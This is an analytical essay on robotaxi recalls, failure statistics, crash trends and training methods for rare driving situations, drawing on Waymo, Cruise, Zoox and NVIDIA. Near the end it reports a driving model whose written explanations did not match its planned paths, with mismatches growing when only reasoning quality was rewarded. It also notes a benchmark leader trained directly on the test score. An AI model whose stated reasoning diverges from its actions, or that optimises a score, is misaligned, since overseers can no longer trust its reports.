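The eight Waymo recalls cover 57 events, if each of the 12 school bus citations counts as one. Gates, school buses, construction zones and closed lanes account for 52 of them, and the pole, the flood and the police directions account for one each. Counting recalls therefore gives one flooded road the same weight as 16 collisions with gates and chains.

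Scrutiny has grown too. When Waymo filed its first recall, NHTSA had not yet opened the investigation that led to the gates recall. By late 2026, the NTSB and California's DMV were also examining the cars' behaviour, and Austin's school buses had cameras. However, crash-reporting thresholds rose in June 2025, so fewer crashes had to be reported.

Recalls per mile fell even though more scrutiny should have raised them. This is mild evidence of improvement, though it could also mean that Waymo now combines more events into each recall.

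### Sorting the recalls by cause

Another way to look for progress is to check whether new recalls repeat old mistakes. Seven of the 12 recalls by Waymo and Cruise fit into four plausible groups. A group is a failure class only if one change could have prevented all the recalls in it.

| Possible class | Recalls | Could one change have prevented all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Mispredicted motion of linked bodies | Towed pickup, articulated bus | Probably not |
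| Thin or low obstacles | Utility pole, gates and chains | Only some of the collisions |
| One driving rule wrongly outranking another | School buses, construction zones | Possibly |
| Hazard detected but underrated | Flooded road | Only one member |

The same fix would not have prevented both the pickup collisions and the bus collision, although both cases involved two linked bodies. Waymo's software apparently relied too little on the link, and Cruise's relied on it too much. Giving the link more weight might have prevented the pickup collisions but would have made the bus collision more likely.

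The pole was a thin obstacle, but the car had detected it and given it too low a damage score, so this failure could just as well be grouped with the flood. A single change making the software more cautious about anything it detected but could not judge might have helped in both cases, but it would also have made the cars stop for plastic bags and puddles.

The school bus and construction zone failures are the best candidates for a real class of failure. In both cases, another aim overrode the rule that should have held the car back. Correcting the priorities in one case doesn't fix the other. But after finding the school bus fault in October 2025, Waymo could have checked what might override each rule that tells a car to stop or keep out. Thirty rules would make 435 pairs, which is few enough to test in simulation. Such a check might have found the construction zone fault before the first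 listed entry in April 2026. Waymo hasn't said whether it made one, and where a neural network ranks the options, there may be no explicit list of rules to check.

The remaining five recalls fit none of these groups. Cruise issued three, over a left turn, the dragging of a pedestrian and hard braking, and Waymo issued two, over closed lanes and police directions.

How repetitive the recalls look depends on how broadly the failures are classified. If the only classes are perception, prediction and planning, at least nine of the 12 recalls repeat an earlier kind of failure, and a critic can say that the companies keep making the same mistakes. If each class is an exact mechanism, such as a bus whose rear section hides its front, almost every recall is new, and the company can say that it has never had to fix the same thing twice, with the closed freeway lanes as a possible exception. Both descriptions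 are accurate. Choosing between them would require knowing how much each software change covered, and the recall reports seldom contain enough detail.

### Estimating what is still unseen

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 species appear only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

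To see why it works, suppose that kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all failures. The chance of seeing that kind exactly once in N failures is N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by N leaves:

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

Each term is the share of failures that are of kind i, multiplied by the chance that none of N − 1 failures is of that kind. The sum is therefore the expected share of failures belonging to kinds unseen after N − 1 failures, which is nearly the same as the share after N.

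For the 12 recalls, the estimate ranges from 0% to 100% depending on how they are sorted. If the kinds are perception, prediction and planning, each has occurred more than once, so the estimate is 0%. If the kinds are the four groups above plus a separate kind for each of the other five recalls, six kinds have occurred once, so the estimate is 50%. If every recall is its own kind, the estimate is 100%.

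An estimate based on individual events would have predicted the 2026 recalls poorly, even though there are more events than recalls. By the end of 2025, Waymo's four recalls covered 31 events of four kinds, and only one kind, the utility pole collision, had occurred just once. The estimated chance that the next event would be of a new kind would have been 1/31, or about 3%. All 26 events in the 2026 recalls were of kinds absent from the earlier ones.

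The estimate failed partly because Good-Turing assumes that future observations come from the same source as past ones, and the cars had started driving in new places. Of the 26 events, 24 were on freeways or their ramps. Recalls are also a selective sample of failures. Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses and hit gate arms in 2026, but none of that year's recalls include those events.

The speed of repair also distorts the counts. If engineers perfectly fixed every fault after its first failure, each kind would occur exactly once and the estimate would stay at 100%, even when hardly any faults were left. Slow repair allows repeat failures, which lower the estimate without making the unseen faults any rarer. Gates and chains contributed 16 events largely because the cars kept hitting them for two years.

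Waymo could avoid this problem by replaying a large sample of its recorded drives in simulation on one fixed version of the software and sorting the failures, so that no repairs affect the count. It could also count kinds of situation instead of failures, because a software update does not change how often a police officer directs traffic. If 1,000 consecutive requests for remote assistance included 80 kinds of situation that each appeared only once, about 8% of future requests would involve a new kind of situation. Waymo has published no such count.

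### Zoox and the failures of other companies

One company's cars may fail in ways that another company's cars already have. Zoox filed five recalls between March 2025 and July 2026, and two of them involved problems similar to earlier failures at Cruise.

One is the hard-braking recall, which covered 258 vehicles that might brake hard when a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk (*Ads software may cause unexpected hard braking*, 2025). The general danger was public knowledge, because NHTSA had opened its investigation into Cruise's hard braking 16 months before Zoox's two collisions.

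The other recall concerned people lying on the ground. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a stopped or barely moving Zoox car could lose track of a person lying right next to it and then drive off. Zoox filed the report 19 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. But Zoox's cars had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff, so Zoox had at least partly addressed the kind of failure that ended Cruise's service. The remaining gap was narrower, and mainly affected someone who ended up beside the car without being hit by it.

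The other three have no close match among Cruise's or Waymo's recalls. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025) describes wrong predictions about vehicles that approach slowly from the side and stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* concerns cars that crossed lane lines near intersections for no reason. The last recall was over smoke. Zoox has not recalled its cars over poles, gates or school buses, but this is weak evidence that it learned from Waymo, because its fleet is so small (105 driverless cars in the smoke recall).

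A competitor can learn from a recall report which behaviour to test for. The report does not include the sensor data or the corrected software, so each company still has to check whether its own cars have the fault and develop its own repair.

### What a clean run proves

The simplest evidence that a repair worked is a long run without a repeat of the failure. If a car gets through n encounters with the situation that caused the failure without failing again, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per encounter. This is because, if the car fails with probability p at each encounter, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3.

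School buses are a good case for the rule of three because the cars meet them often. By Waymo's account, its cars went about 20 school weeks without a citation before NHTSA opened its recall query. Waymo says the cars meet "thousands" of school buses a week. If that means 2,000, a cautious reading, they had 40,000 encounters without a citation, and the rule puts the failure rate below 3/40,000, or about one in 13,000. If only a quarter of those buses had their lights flashing and stop arms out, the limit rises to about one in 3,300.

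We can estimate the weekly citation rate without guessing how often the cars encounter buses. Twenty weeks without a citation put the rate below 3/20 a week, or one every six or seven weeks, which is well under Austin's winter rate. The evidence about violations is weaker, because police can issue a citation only if someone sees or films a car passing a bus. If only one violation in five led to a citation, the cars could still be committing up to 0.75 violations a week.

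Very low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate. To show that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in a million, Waymo would need three million encounters without a failure. At 2,000 encounters a week, that would take more than 40 school years.

The evidence on the towed pickup is better now than it was soon after the repair, but still limited. If the cars encounter such a truck once every 10 million miles, they have encountered about 34 since Waymo updated them, with no known collision. The rule then gives an upper limit of 9% on the chance of hitting the next one. But that encounter rate was a guess based on a single tow truck. If the true rate is one per 50 million miles, the cars have encountered only about seven, and the upper limit is roughly 35%.

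The rule of three also assumes that nothing important changes. No entries into a closed freeway lane were listed for the 14 weeks of summer 2026, which implies a rate below about one every five weeks. Over the next 40 days there were 11, about nine times that limit. Whether conditions had changed or the list had left out the summer, an outsider relying on the summer record would have expected too few.

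### The trend in crashes

Crashes are a more consistent measure than recalls, because companies have to report any crash that causes an injury or sets off an airbag. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the official descriptions of crashes up to December 2024 and selected those a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.75 such crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024. Crashes with injuries fell from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles.

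The fall was not just a result of driving in easier places, because the overall rate dropped in both Phoenix and San Francisco. Human drivers' rates in the same areas hardly changed, so the roads had not become much safer. But the injury figures come from only about six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024. If the true rates had stayed constant, the chance of a drop at least as large as the one observed would have been about 3% for injury crashes and about 12% for all police-reportable crashes. The cars probably got safer between those two years, but by an uncertain amount.

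Trends after 2024 are harder to see because Waymo publishes cumulative rates. Its peer-reviewed studies, including one from 2025 covering 56.7 million miles, generally do the same. Waymo says that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics and that vehicle safety researchers commonly combine software releases. Cumulative rates are reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but they make recent changes hard to detect. If the injury crash rate had doubled on 1 July 2026, the cumulative rate would have risen by only about 16% after three months.

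Subtracting the earlier cumulative total from the later one gives a rough rate for the first half of 2026. The earlier figures come from the version of Waymo's page with data to December 2025. The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions given on the page.

| | To December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 100.6 million |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 0 |
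| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 48 | 32 |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 122 | 61 |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The injury rate fell slightly and the airbag rate rose slightly, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The second column also includes Atlanta's miles from 2025, which Waymo added later. The absence of new serious crashes is encouraging but inconclusive. At the earlier rate, the expected number over that distance was 1.8, and the chance of having none was 17%. Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report, so a recent serious crash could be missing.

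Comparisons with earlier figures are risky because Waymo has probably changed how it counts airbag crashes. A worked example on the same page gives 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles. If that count were comparable with the later ones, there would have been 34 crashes in the first 71 million miles, 14 in the next 100 million and 32 in the 100 million after that, and such large swings are implausible.

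Industry-wide figures do not clearly show whether failures are becoming rarer. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that driverless incidents in the United States fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But it calculates the 2025 mileage by assuming that Waymo drove between 49% and 68% of all automated miles. Waymo's share was very likely rising after Cruise stopped operating, which would make the true mileage lower than estimated and the fall in the incident rate smaller. The stricter reporting thresholds of June 2025 may also have removed some minor incidents from the count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found a downward trend between 2020 and 2024, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The paper also divided incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

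Waymo's crash rate most likely fell between 2023 and 2024 and was roughly steady in the first half of 2026, while the company was adding cities and freeways.

### Why odd failures barely affect the crash rate

Waymo argues that its low crash rate shows its cars can handle many of the challenging situations human drivers face. This is a good argument about dangers that are common and often injure people, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but it is much weaker for the failures behind the recalls.

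Waymo's cars are mainly responsible for only a minority of the crashes in the statistics. Teoh and colleagues examined 64 police-reportable crashes and found that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. Halving those crashes would have reduced the total by at most 8%. A company could therefore fix many faults, or introduce a few, with little effect on its overall crash rate.

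The recalled failures also rarely hurt anyone. Only 20 of the 57 events are known to have been collisions. A car that hit a pole or a gate and injured someone would normally count as a single-vehicle crash, and Waymo lists two such crashes with injuries in 271.3 million miles. That total has not risen since the end of 2025, even though the cars were entering construction zones during the same months.

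In the autumn of 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in 40 days, or about once every two million miles the fleet drove. That is nearly as often as they had crashes with injuries, but nobody was hit, so the entries didn't add to the crash rate. At that pace, the fleet would make about 100 entries a year, and if one in 100 seriously injured a road worker, it would cause about one such crash a year. Based on its record so far, the fleet would have about two serious crashes a year at its current mileage. This fault would therefore raise the serious crash rate by almost half, but it could still take years to distinguish the increase from chance.

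Some failures do harm without a collision. A later Verge article reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must send to NHTSA. Even a collision in a closed freeway lane might not change Waymo's published crash rates, which it calculates for surface streets.

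## Can broader training or reasoning replace case-by-case fixes?

A company could try to change the driving system so that a whole class of failures disappears, including in situations its cars have never met, rather than repair each failure after it happens. Such a change is more valuable when the tail is heavier. In the heavy-tailed model, halving the failure rate by driving and fixing requires total mileage to grow to four times its current level if a is 0.5, and 32 times if a is 0.8. A training method that halved the rate would make that extra driving unnecessary.

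### Why dangerous situations are hard to learn

Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them (Liu and Feng, 2022, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*). Broader training has to overcome this problem.

Training computes a small change to a neural network's parameters from each example, then applies the average of many such changes. In Liu and Feng's analysis, the changes from ordinary driving cancel out on average and do not improve safety, but their random variation can obscure the few useful changes from dangerous moments.

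Let X be the change that one example suggests, and let ρ be the share of examples that are dangerous. Liu and Feng compared two averages over n examples:

μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ

μ₂ = (1/n) Σ XᵢDᵢ

Here Dᵢ is 1 if example i is dangerous and 0 if it is ordinary. Both averages have the same expected value, μ, because the ordinary suggestions cancel out, but μ₁ is noisier. Suppose the suggestions are typically as large in ordinary driving as in dangerous moments. The mean of X²D is then ρ times the mean of X², written E[X²], and the variance of a single term in μ₂ is:

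ρE[X²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[X²] − μ²)

The right-hand side is ρ times the variance of a single term in μ₁. If one example in a million is dangerous, including the ordinary ones makes the variance at least a million times larger, so training needs at least a million times as many examples to find the right change with the same precision.

The real penalty is probably smaller. Liu and Feng note that their assumption about size fits best at the start of training, and a network that already drives well should need only small changes for ordinary scenes. But leaving out ordinary examples removes only noise. A million examples would still contain one dangerous moment on average, so engineers have to find or create more.

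Liu and Feng suggest training cars on rare events, having them reason from ordinary events to rare ones, or making rare events less frequent, for example with roadside sensors that see around corners. Restricting the conditions in which the cars drive also makes such events less frequent. People mostly rely on reasoning. Liu and Feng point out that learner drivers usually train for less than 100 hours, though this leaves out the many years a learner has already spent watching how people and objects behave.

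### Generating the missing examples

Engineers who want to train on rare events must first decide which moments count as dangerous. A network has to learn from near misses that the car handled correctly as well as from crashes. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model in stages, each with a higher share of dangerous examples than the last, to predict how likely a dangerous event is in the next moment.

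Waymo can also generate examples. In February 2026 it introduced the Waymo World Model, a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record as the car moves through a scene. Some older simulators reconstruct scenes from recorded drives, and their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. A learned simulator like Waymo's can fill in views that no camera recorded.

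Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large collection of videos, and then trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change what the robotaxi does, to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users, or describe a new scene in words. The simulator can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo car would have recorded on the same drive.

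Waymo's demonstrations of generated scenes include an elephant, a tornado, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. That street is obviously impassable, but it was less clear whether a car could drive through the water on the flooded road in San Antonio two months later. To train a car for unclear cases, engineers have to decide how deep is too deep, and generated water may not have a definite depth. Waymo has not published a measurement of how much training on such scenes improves its cars' driving.

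Engineers also have to think of a situation before they can describe it to the simulator, and a pickup towed backwards with its front wheels turned is much less obvious than a flood.

A simulator that can produce almost any situation does not reveal which ones matter. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) expresses the goal of testing as estimating a probability:

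p = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

X now stands for a traffic situation, f(X) for how safely the car handles it, and γ for the safety threshold. P₀ describes how often each situation occurs in normal traffic. Simulation can find situations in which f(X) is low, but engineers have to estimate P₀ from data collected on real roads. Without P₀, they cannot tell whether a failure involving an elephant deserves more work than one involving a gate. Liu and Feng also warn that overestimating the chance of dangerous behaviour leads to overcautious driving, so training on too many generated dangers could make the cars too cautious.

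Other developers will soon have similar tools. In June, the chip company NVIDIA (2026), which also develops driving models, announced OmniDreams, a simulator for rare situations.

### Larger driving models

Better examples help only if the model can learn general lessons from them. In a system made of separate parts, the perception software typically gives the planning software a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The planning software cannot use anything missing from that list, such as a driver's wave. An end-to-end system uses one neural network, or several trained as one, to turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. It can therefore use any detail that proved helpful in training. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems.

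The Waymo Foundation Model runs a fast network side by side with a slower one that has more general knowledge. The fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. The slower one interprets camera images. It is a vision-language model, which learns from both images and text, and Waymo trained it with Google's Gemini. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

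Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so the fast network finds room to pass. But the vision-language model can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

The networks exchange long strings of numbers whose meaning they learned in training, as in a pure end-to-end system. But they also produce explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which Waymo's separate safety checks can use. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. Waymo says the smaller models keep the large ones' superior performance, but it has not published results showing whether that holds for rare situations.

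Waymo also said in August 2026 that a vision-language model could help the car interpret a police officer's hand signals at a crash. Such a model might not have prevented the recall over police directions less than three months later, because the car had apparently understood the officer and then lost the instruction.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo's experience makes his claim somewhat more credible, but the company hasn't published the comparison. Axios also pointed out that strict standards would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

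More data may also bring diminishing returns. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA trained a small driving model on different numbers of video clips and measured how far its planned paths were from those the cars had driven. Going from 100,000 clips to 500,000 cut the average error by 13%, but quadrupling the data to two million cut it by less than 1%. NVIDIA kept the total amount of training fixed, so the model saw each clip in the largest set fewer times, and the extra data might have helped more with longer training. A model 14 times larger had an 11% lower error. These tests covered driving in general, so they don't show how much either change helped in rare situations.

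### A test built from rare situations

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 short recordings of rare driving situations. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, an automated search selected about 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

That is about one mile in 3,300, which is common for a large fleet. At 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would drive about 1,200 such miles. The towed pickup is much rarer, at perhaps one encounter in 10 million miles.

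The search looked for road closures, flooded roads and uniformed people directing traffic, among other things. Waymo therefore knew about these kinds of situations in advance, but its cars still did not handle them reliably, and it recalled them over all three in 2026. Tech Brew (2026) makes a similar point about school buses, which are too common to count as edge cases.

To score a model, Xu and colleagues chose a critical moment in each recording and had trained raters grade, from 0 to 10, three possible paths for the next five seconds. Raters deducted two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. The model receives the camera images, the car's recent movement and a simple route instruction, then plans its own path. If that path is close enough to a graded one after three and five seconds, it gets the same grade. At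 normal speeds, the three-second limits are one metre sideways and four metres along the road. Beyond the limits, the grade falls steeply, but never below 4.

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | Path generator without a language model | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Language model | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | Path generator without a language model | 7.78 |
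| Poutine | Language model | 7.99 |

All three language models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Poutine, one of the three, scored highest, but UniPlan beat the other two, and AutoVLA barely beat a small network that doesn't reason this way. Poutine's developers had also used this score as the reward in training, which probably explains part of its lead.

The minimum grade of 4 makes serious mistakes hard to see in the average score. A model that scored 9 in 80% of situations and went badly wrong in the other 20%, scoring 4, would average 8, slightly above Poutine's score. The test also ends before the car moves, so a model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

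### Models that reason in words

NVIDIA designed Alpamayo-R1 to reason through unfamiliar situations in words. The model takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, such as moving right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans the car's path for about the next six seconds. In principle, it could handle a layout it has never seen by combining ideas it learned separately, such as what a barrier is for and what workers do behind one.

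NVIDIA trained it in three stages:

1. The model learned to produce paths from recorded driving.
2. It learned to imitate explanations attached to 700,000 video clips. Each explanation had to link a specific decision to causes that were visible before the car acted.
3. It generated its own explanations and paths, and NVIDIA rewarded sound reasoning (as judged by a larger model), actions that matched the explanation, and safe, smooth driving.

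On a set of difficult situations, a version of the model that wrote explanations had an average path error of 0.87 metres, 12% less than a version that produced only paths. About half of this gain came from naming the manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lanes, without a full explanation. The score counts only the most accurate of the six paths the model proposes, so it does not show whether a car would have chosen that path.

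NVIDIA then let the models drive through 75 difficult 20-second scenes in a simulator. The figures after the plus-or-minus signs show the uncertainty.

| Result | Paths only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between incidents of either kind | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
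| The same, without close encounters from behind | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

Writing explanations probably helped the car stay on the road. The drop in close encounters was roughly one scene in 75, which is too small to mean anything. The last row, which excludes encounters NVIDIA did not consider the car's fault, shows no real improvement. NVIDIA also left out incidents in which the car was more than four metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable there, so some of the strangest failures may be missing.

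Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning on their own. Smaller models may be fast enough. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan in road tests. A car at 65 mph travels about three metres in that time. But larger models, which tend to reason better, take longer.

NVIDIA's newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, about three times as many as the previous generation. NVIDIA presents it mainly for use in data centres, to label recordings and train smaller models for cars. In the company's own tests, it came first on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, 15 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23 ahead of GPT-4o. Both are general models from 2024 and 2025, so the result does not show whether a specialised driving model still outperforms the best general ones.

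NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (June 2026) announced two more public tests. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Test | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's long-tail dataset | Plans the next five seconds | Closeness to paths that people graded |
| LingoQA | Answers questions about driving scenes | Quality of the answers |
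| NVIDIA's reasoning challenge | Reasons in words about rare situations | Quality of the reasoning |
| NVIDIA's closed-loop challenge | Drives in a simulator | How long it drives without causing an incident |

Only the closed-loop challenge lets a small error grow into a large one, as it can on the road. None of the four estimates how often a robotaxi would fail per mile, because the situations do not appear as often as in real traffic.

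### Does driving need general intelligence?

Many critics take odd failures as a sign that driverless cars lack common sense. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public roads keep producing situations that no training data or list of rules covers.
2. People handle most of these situations because they understand what is going on, even if they have never seen anything like it.
3. A patch gives a car the right response to one kind of situation without giving it that understanding.
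4. Patched cars will therefore keep failing in situations that people would find easy.

In his 2023 essay *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for new methods to deal with "the endless array of edge cases". He thought that more complicated fields produce more unexpected cases. Waymo has driven more than 95% of its driverless miles since the essay was published. Its expansion counts against the idea that such cases would keep robotaxis from operating at scale, but its cars have continued to fail in unexpected ways, as Marcus predicted.

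In a more recent example, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* a delivery truck parked on the steep street outside his San Francisco house, with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. An empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks believed it had not detected the driver unloading the truck, so he walked towards it until it backed up. It tried twice more before turning round, apparently after a remote human had directed it. He wrote that any human driver would have understood that the truck was staying put and found another way.

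Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who studies autonomous systems, explains the school bus failures differently. In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), she says they look like the result of a change in architecture, and she suspects that Waymo has moved too far towards end-to-end learning, which she calls "faddish". Waymo's recall report partly supports her. In it, the company attributes the fault to a new prediction method, but also to the order of two explicit rules, which a pure end-to-end system would not have. Her argument supports caution about large models, but not waiting until cars have general intelligence. Wendy Ju, who studies how people interact with robots at Cornell Tech, comes closer to the commonsense argument. She told The Verge that driving near school buses requires judgment between different things a driver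 is supposed to do.

Even if its premises are true, the commonsense argument does not show that driving needs general intelligence unless the remaining failures will also be too frequent or too serious to accept. Brooks does not make that claim. He thinks Waymo has a chance of succeeding and that its profitability will depend on how often its cars need human help.

The case for a narrower system starts from a different standard:

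1. A robotaxi has to keep serious failures rare. It does not have to handle every situation as a person would.
2. Data, simulation and repairs reduce failures in the situations a fleet meets.
3. Scope restrictions keep the cars away from many situations they cannot handle, and a car that is unsure can stop and ask a person.
4. A narrow system can therefore be reliable enough without general intelligence.

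The third premise is the weakest. A car requests help only if it detects its own uncertainty, and the cars that entered closed freeway lanes evidently did not, at least until they were inside. Help also has to be available. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions. According to a Waymo statement that Brooks quotes, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed.

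A example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each of which asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Nine people could handle the requests if they arrived evenly. If a power cut makes every car ask once every six minutes, the company needs 167 people. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so they could act more decisively, which reduces the need for people but leaves more decisions to the cars.

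Scope restrictions work only if a company is willing to use them. Cummings criticised Waymo for refusing to stay away from Austin's schools while children were boarding and leaving buses, which she said would have taken about an hour and a half a day. The school district had asked for a much longer pause, just over eight hours a day, but Waymo could have offered a shorter one or avoided only the streets around schools.

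### Which recalls could understanding have prevented?

The 12 recalls by Waymo and Cruise are a rough test of both arguments. For each failure, the table gives an estimate of whether a driver with an attentive person's understanding of the scene would have avoided it.

| Recalled failure | Known or likely cause | Would understanding have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | Wrong forecast for a vehicle on tow | Probably |
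| Articulated bus | Forecast for a hidden section outweighed what the car could see | Probably |
| Dragged pedestrian | Wrong location for the impact, and a map error | Probably |
| Closed freeway lanes | Poor recognition of closures | Probably |
| Police directions | Instruction lost when the officer was out of sight | Probably |
| Left turn | Forecast relied on lane markings | Partly |
| Utility pole | Low damage score, and no hard road edge on the map | Partly |
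| Gates and chains | Poor detection or a poor response | Partly |
| Flooded road | Water detected, but the car did not stop | Partly |
| Construction zones | Zone missed, or ranked below other hazards | Partly |
| School buses | One rule wrongly outranked another | Little |
| Hard braking | Several errors in measurement and prediction | Little |

The answers are judgments, because the recall reports rarely explain a failure fully. For four of the five marked "probably", a narrow change would also have worked. Software can remember an officer's last instruction, or keep a car still after any collision until a person has checked, without understanding either situation. But engineers would have had to think of these changes before the failures happened, whereas an attentive person can respond well without an earlier example. So the critics are right that something is missing, but a company can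 often add the missing response once it knows about it.

Closed freeway lanes are the critics' strongest example, because the cars kept entering them after repeated fixes. A person who understood that cones mark off a work area would not need to have seen the same arrangement of cones before to know to stay out.

The school bus failures are the best case for fixing problems one at a time, because the cars had stopped correctly before a rule with the wrong priority made them move again. A person who knew why cars stop for school buses would never rank the rules that way, but adding a language model might not have helped. Waymo uses such models to give its driving software "hints", and the same rule could have overridden a correct hint just as it overrode the correct decision to stop.

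General intelligence did not prevent the violation on East Oltorf Street either. A person gave the car the wrong answer, and human drivers passed the bus too. People with common sense still misread images, get distracted and break rules.

### How general models fail

A car with a general model would have its own faults. Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", or produce plausible but false statements, and that a car on the road has no refresh button. NVIDIA found this problem in Alpamayo-R1 before the final stage of training. Shown a construction site, the model described an ordinary drive behind a red car and did not mention the barriers. After further training, it described the barriers and the need to steer around them.

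In some failures, the model's explanation didn't match the path it generated. At a stop sign, an early version wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never continued. A person who explained the right plan would normally carry it out, but the model produces the explanation and the path as separate outputs, so training has to make them agree.

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the car's actions fell from 62% to 53%. Also rewarding agreement between explanations and actions raised that share to 85%. With a safety reward added, close encounters fell from 6.9% to 3.7%, but 17% of the explanations still failed the automatic check for agreement. Some of these may have been sound explanations that the check could not interpret. Even so,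 engineers can't assume that a car will act sensibly because its explanation is sensible.

Written reasoning can help a company find some faults before a crash. If a model's explanation overlooks a barrier, engineers can spot the mistake and correct it, which is an advantage over a network that outputs only a path. But the explanation can be correct when the path is wrong, and engineers who check only the explanation will miss that fault.

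Waymo could test the commonsense argument more directly than any public benchmark does. It has the sensor data from its recalled failures and could replay them to a broad model that was not trained on those events or their fixes. If the model handled most of them correctly, including several different freeway closures, that would be strong evidence that broader training can remove failures before they happen. The test would also need thousands of ordinary drives, because a model could avoid every closed lane by stopping for every cone, which would make it useless as a taxi.
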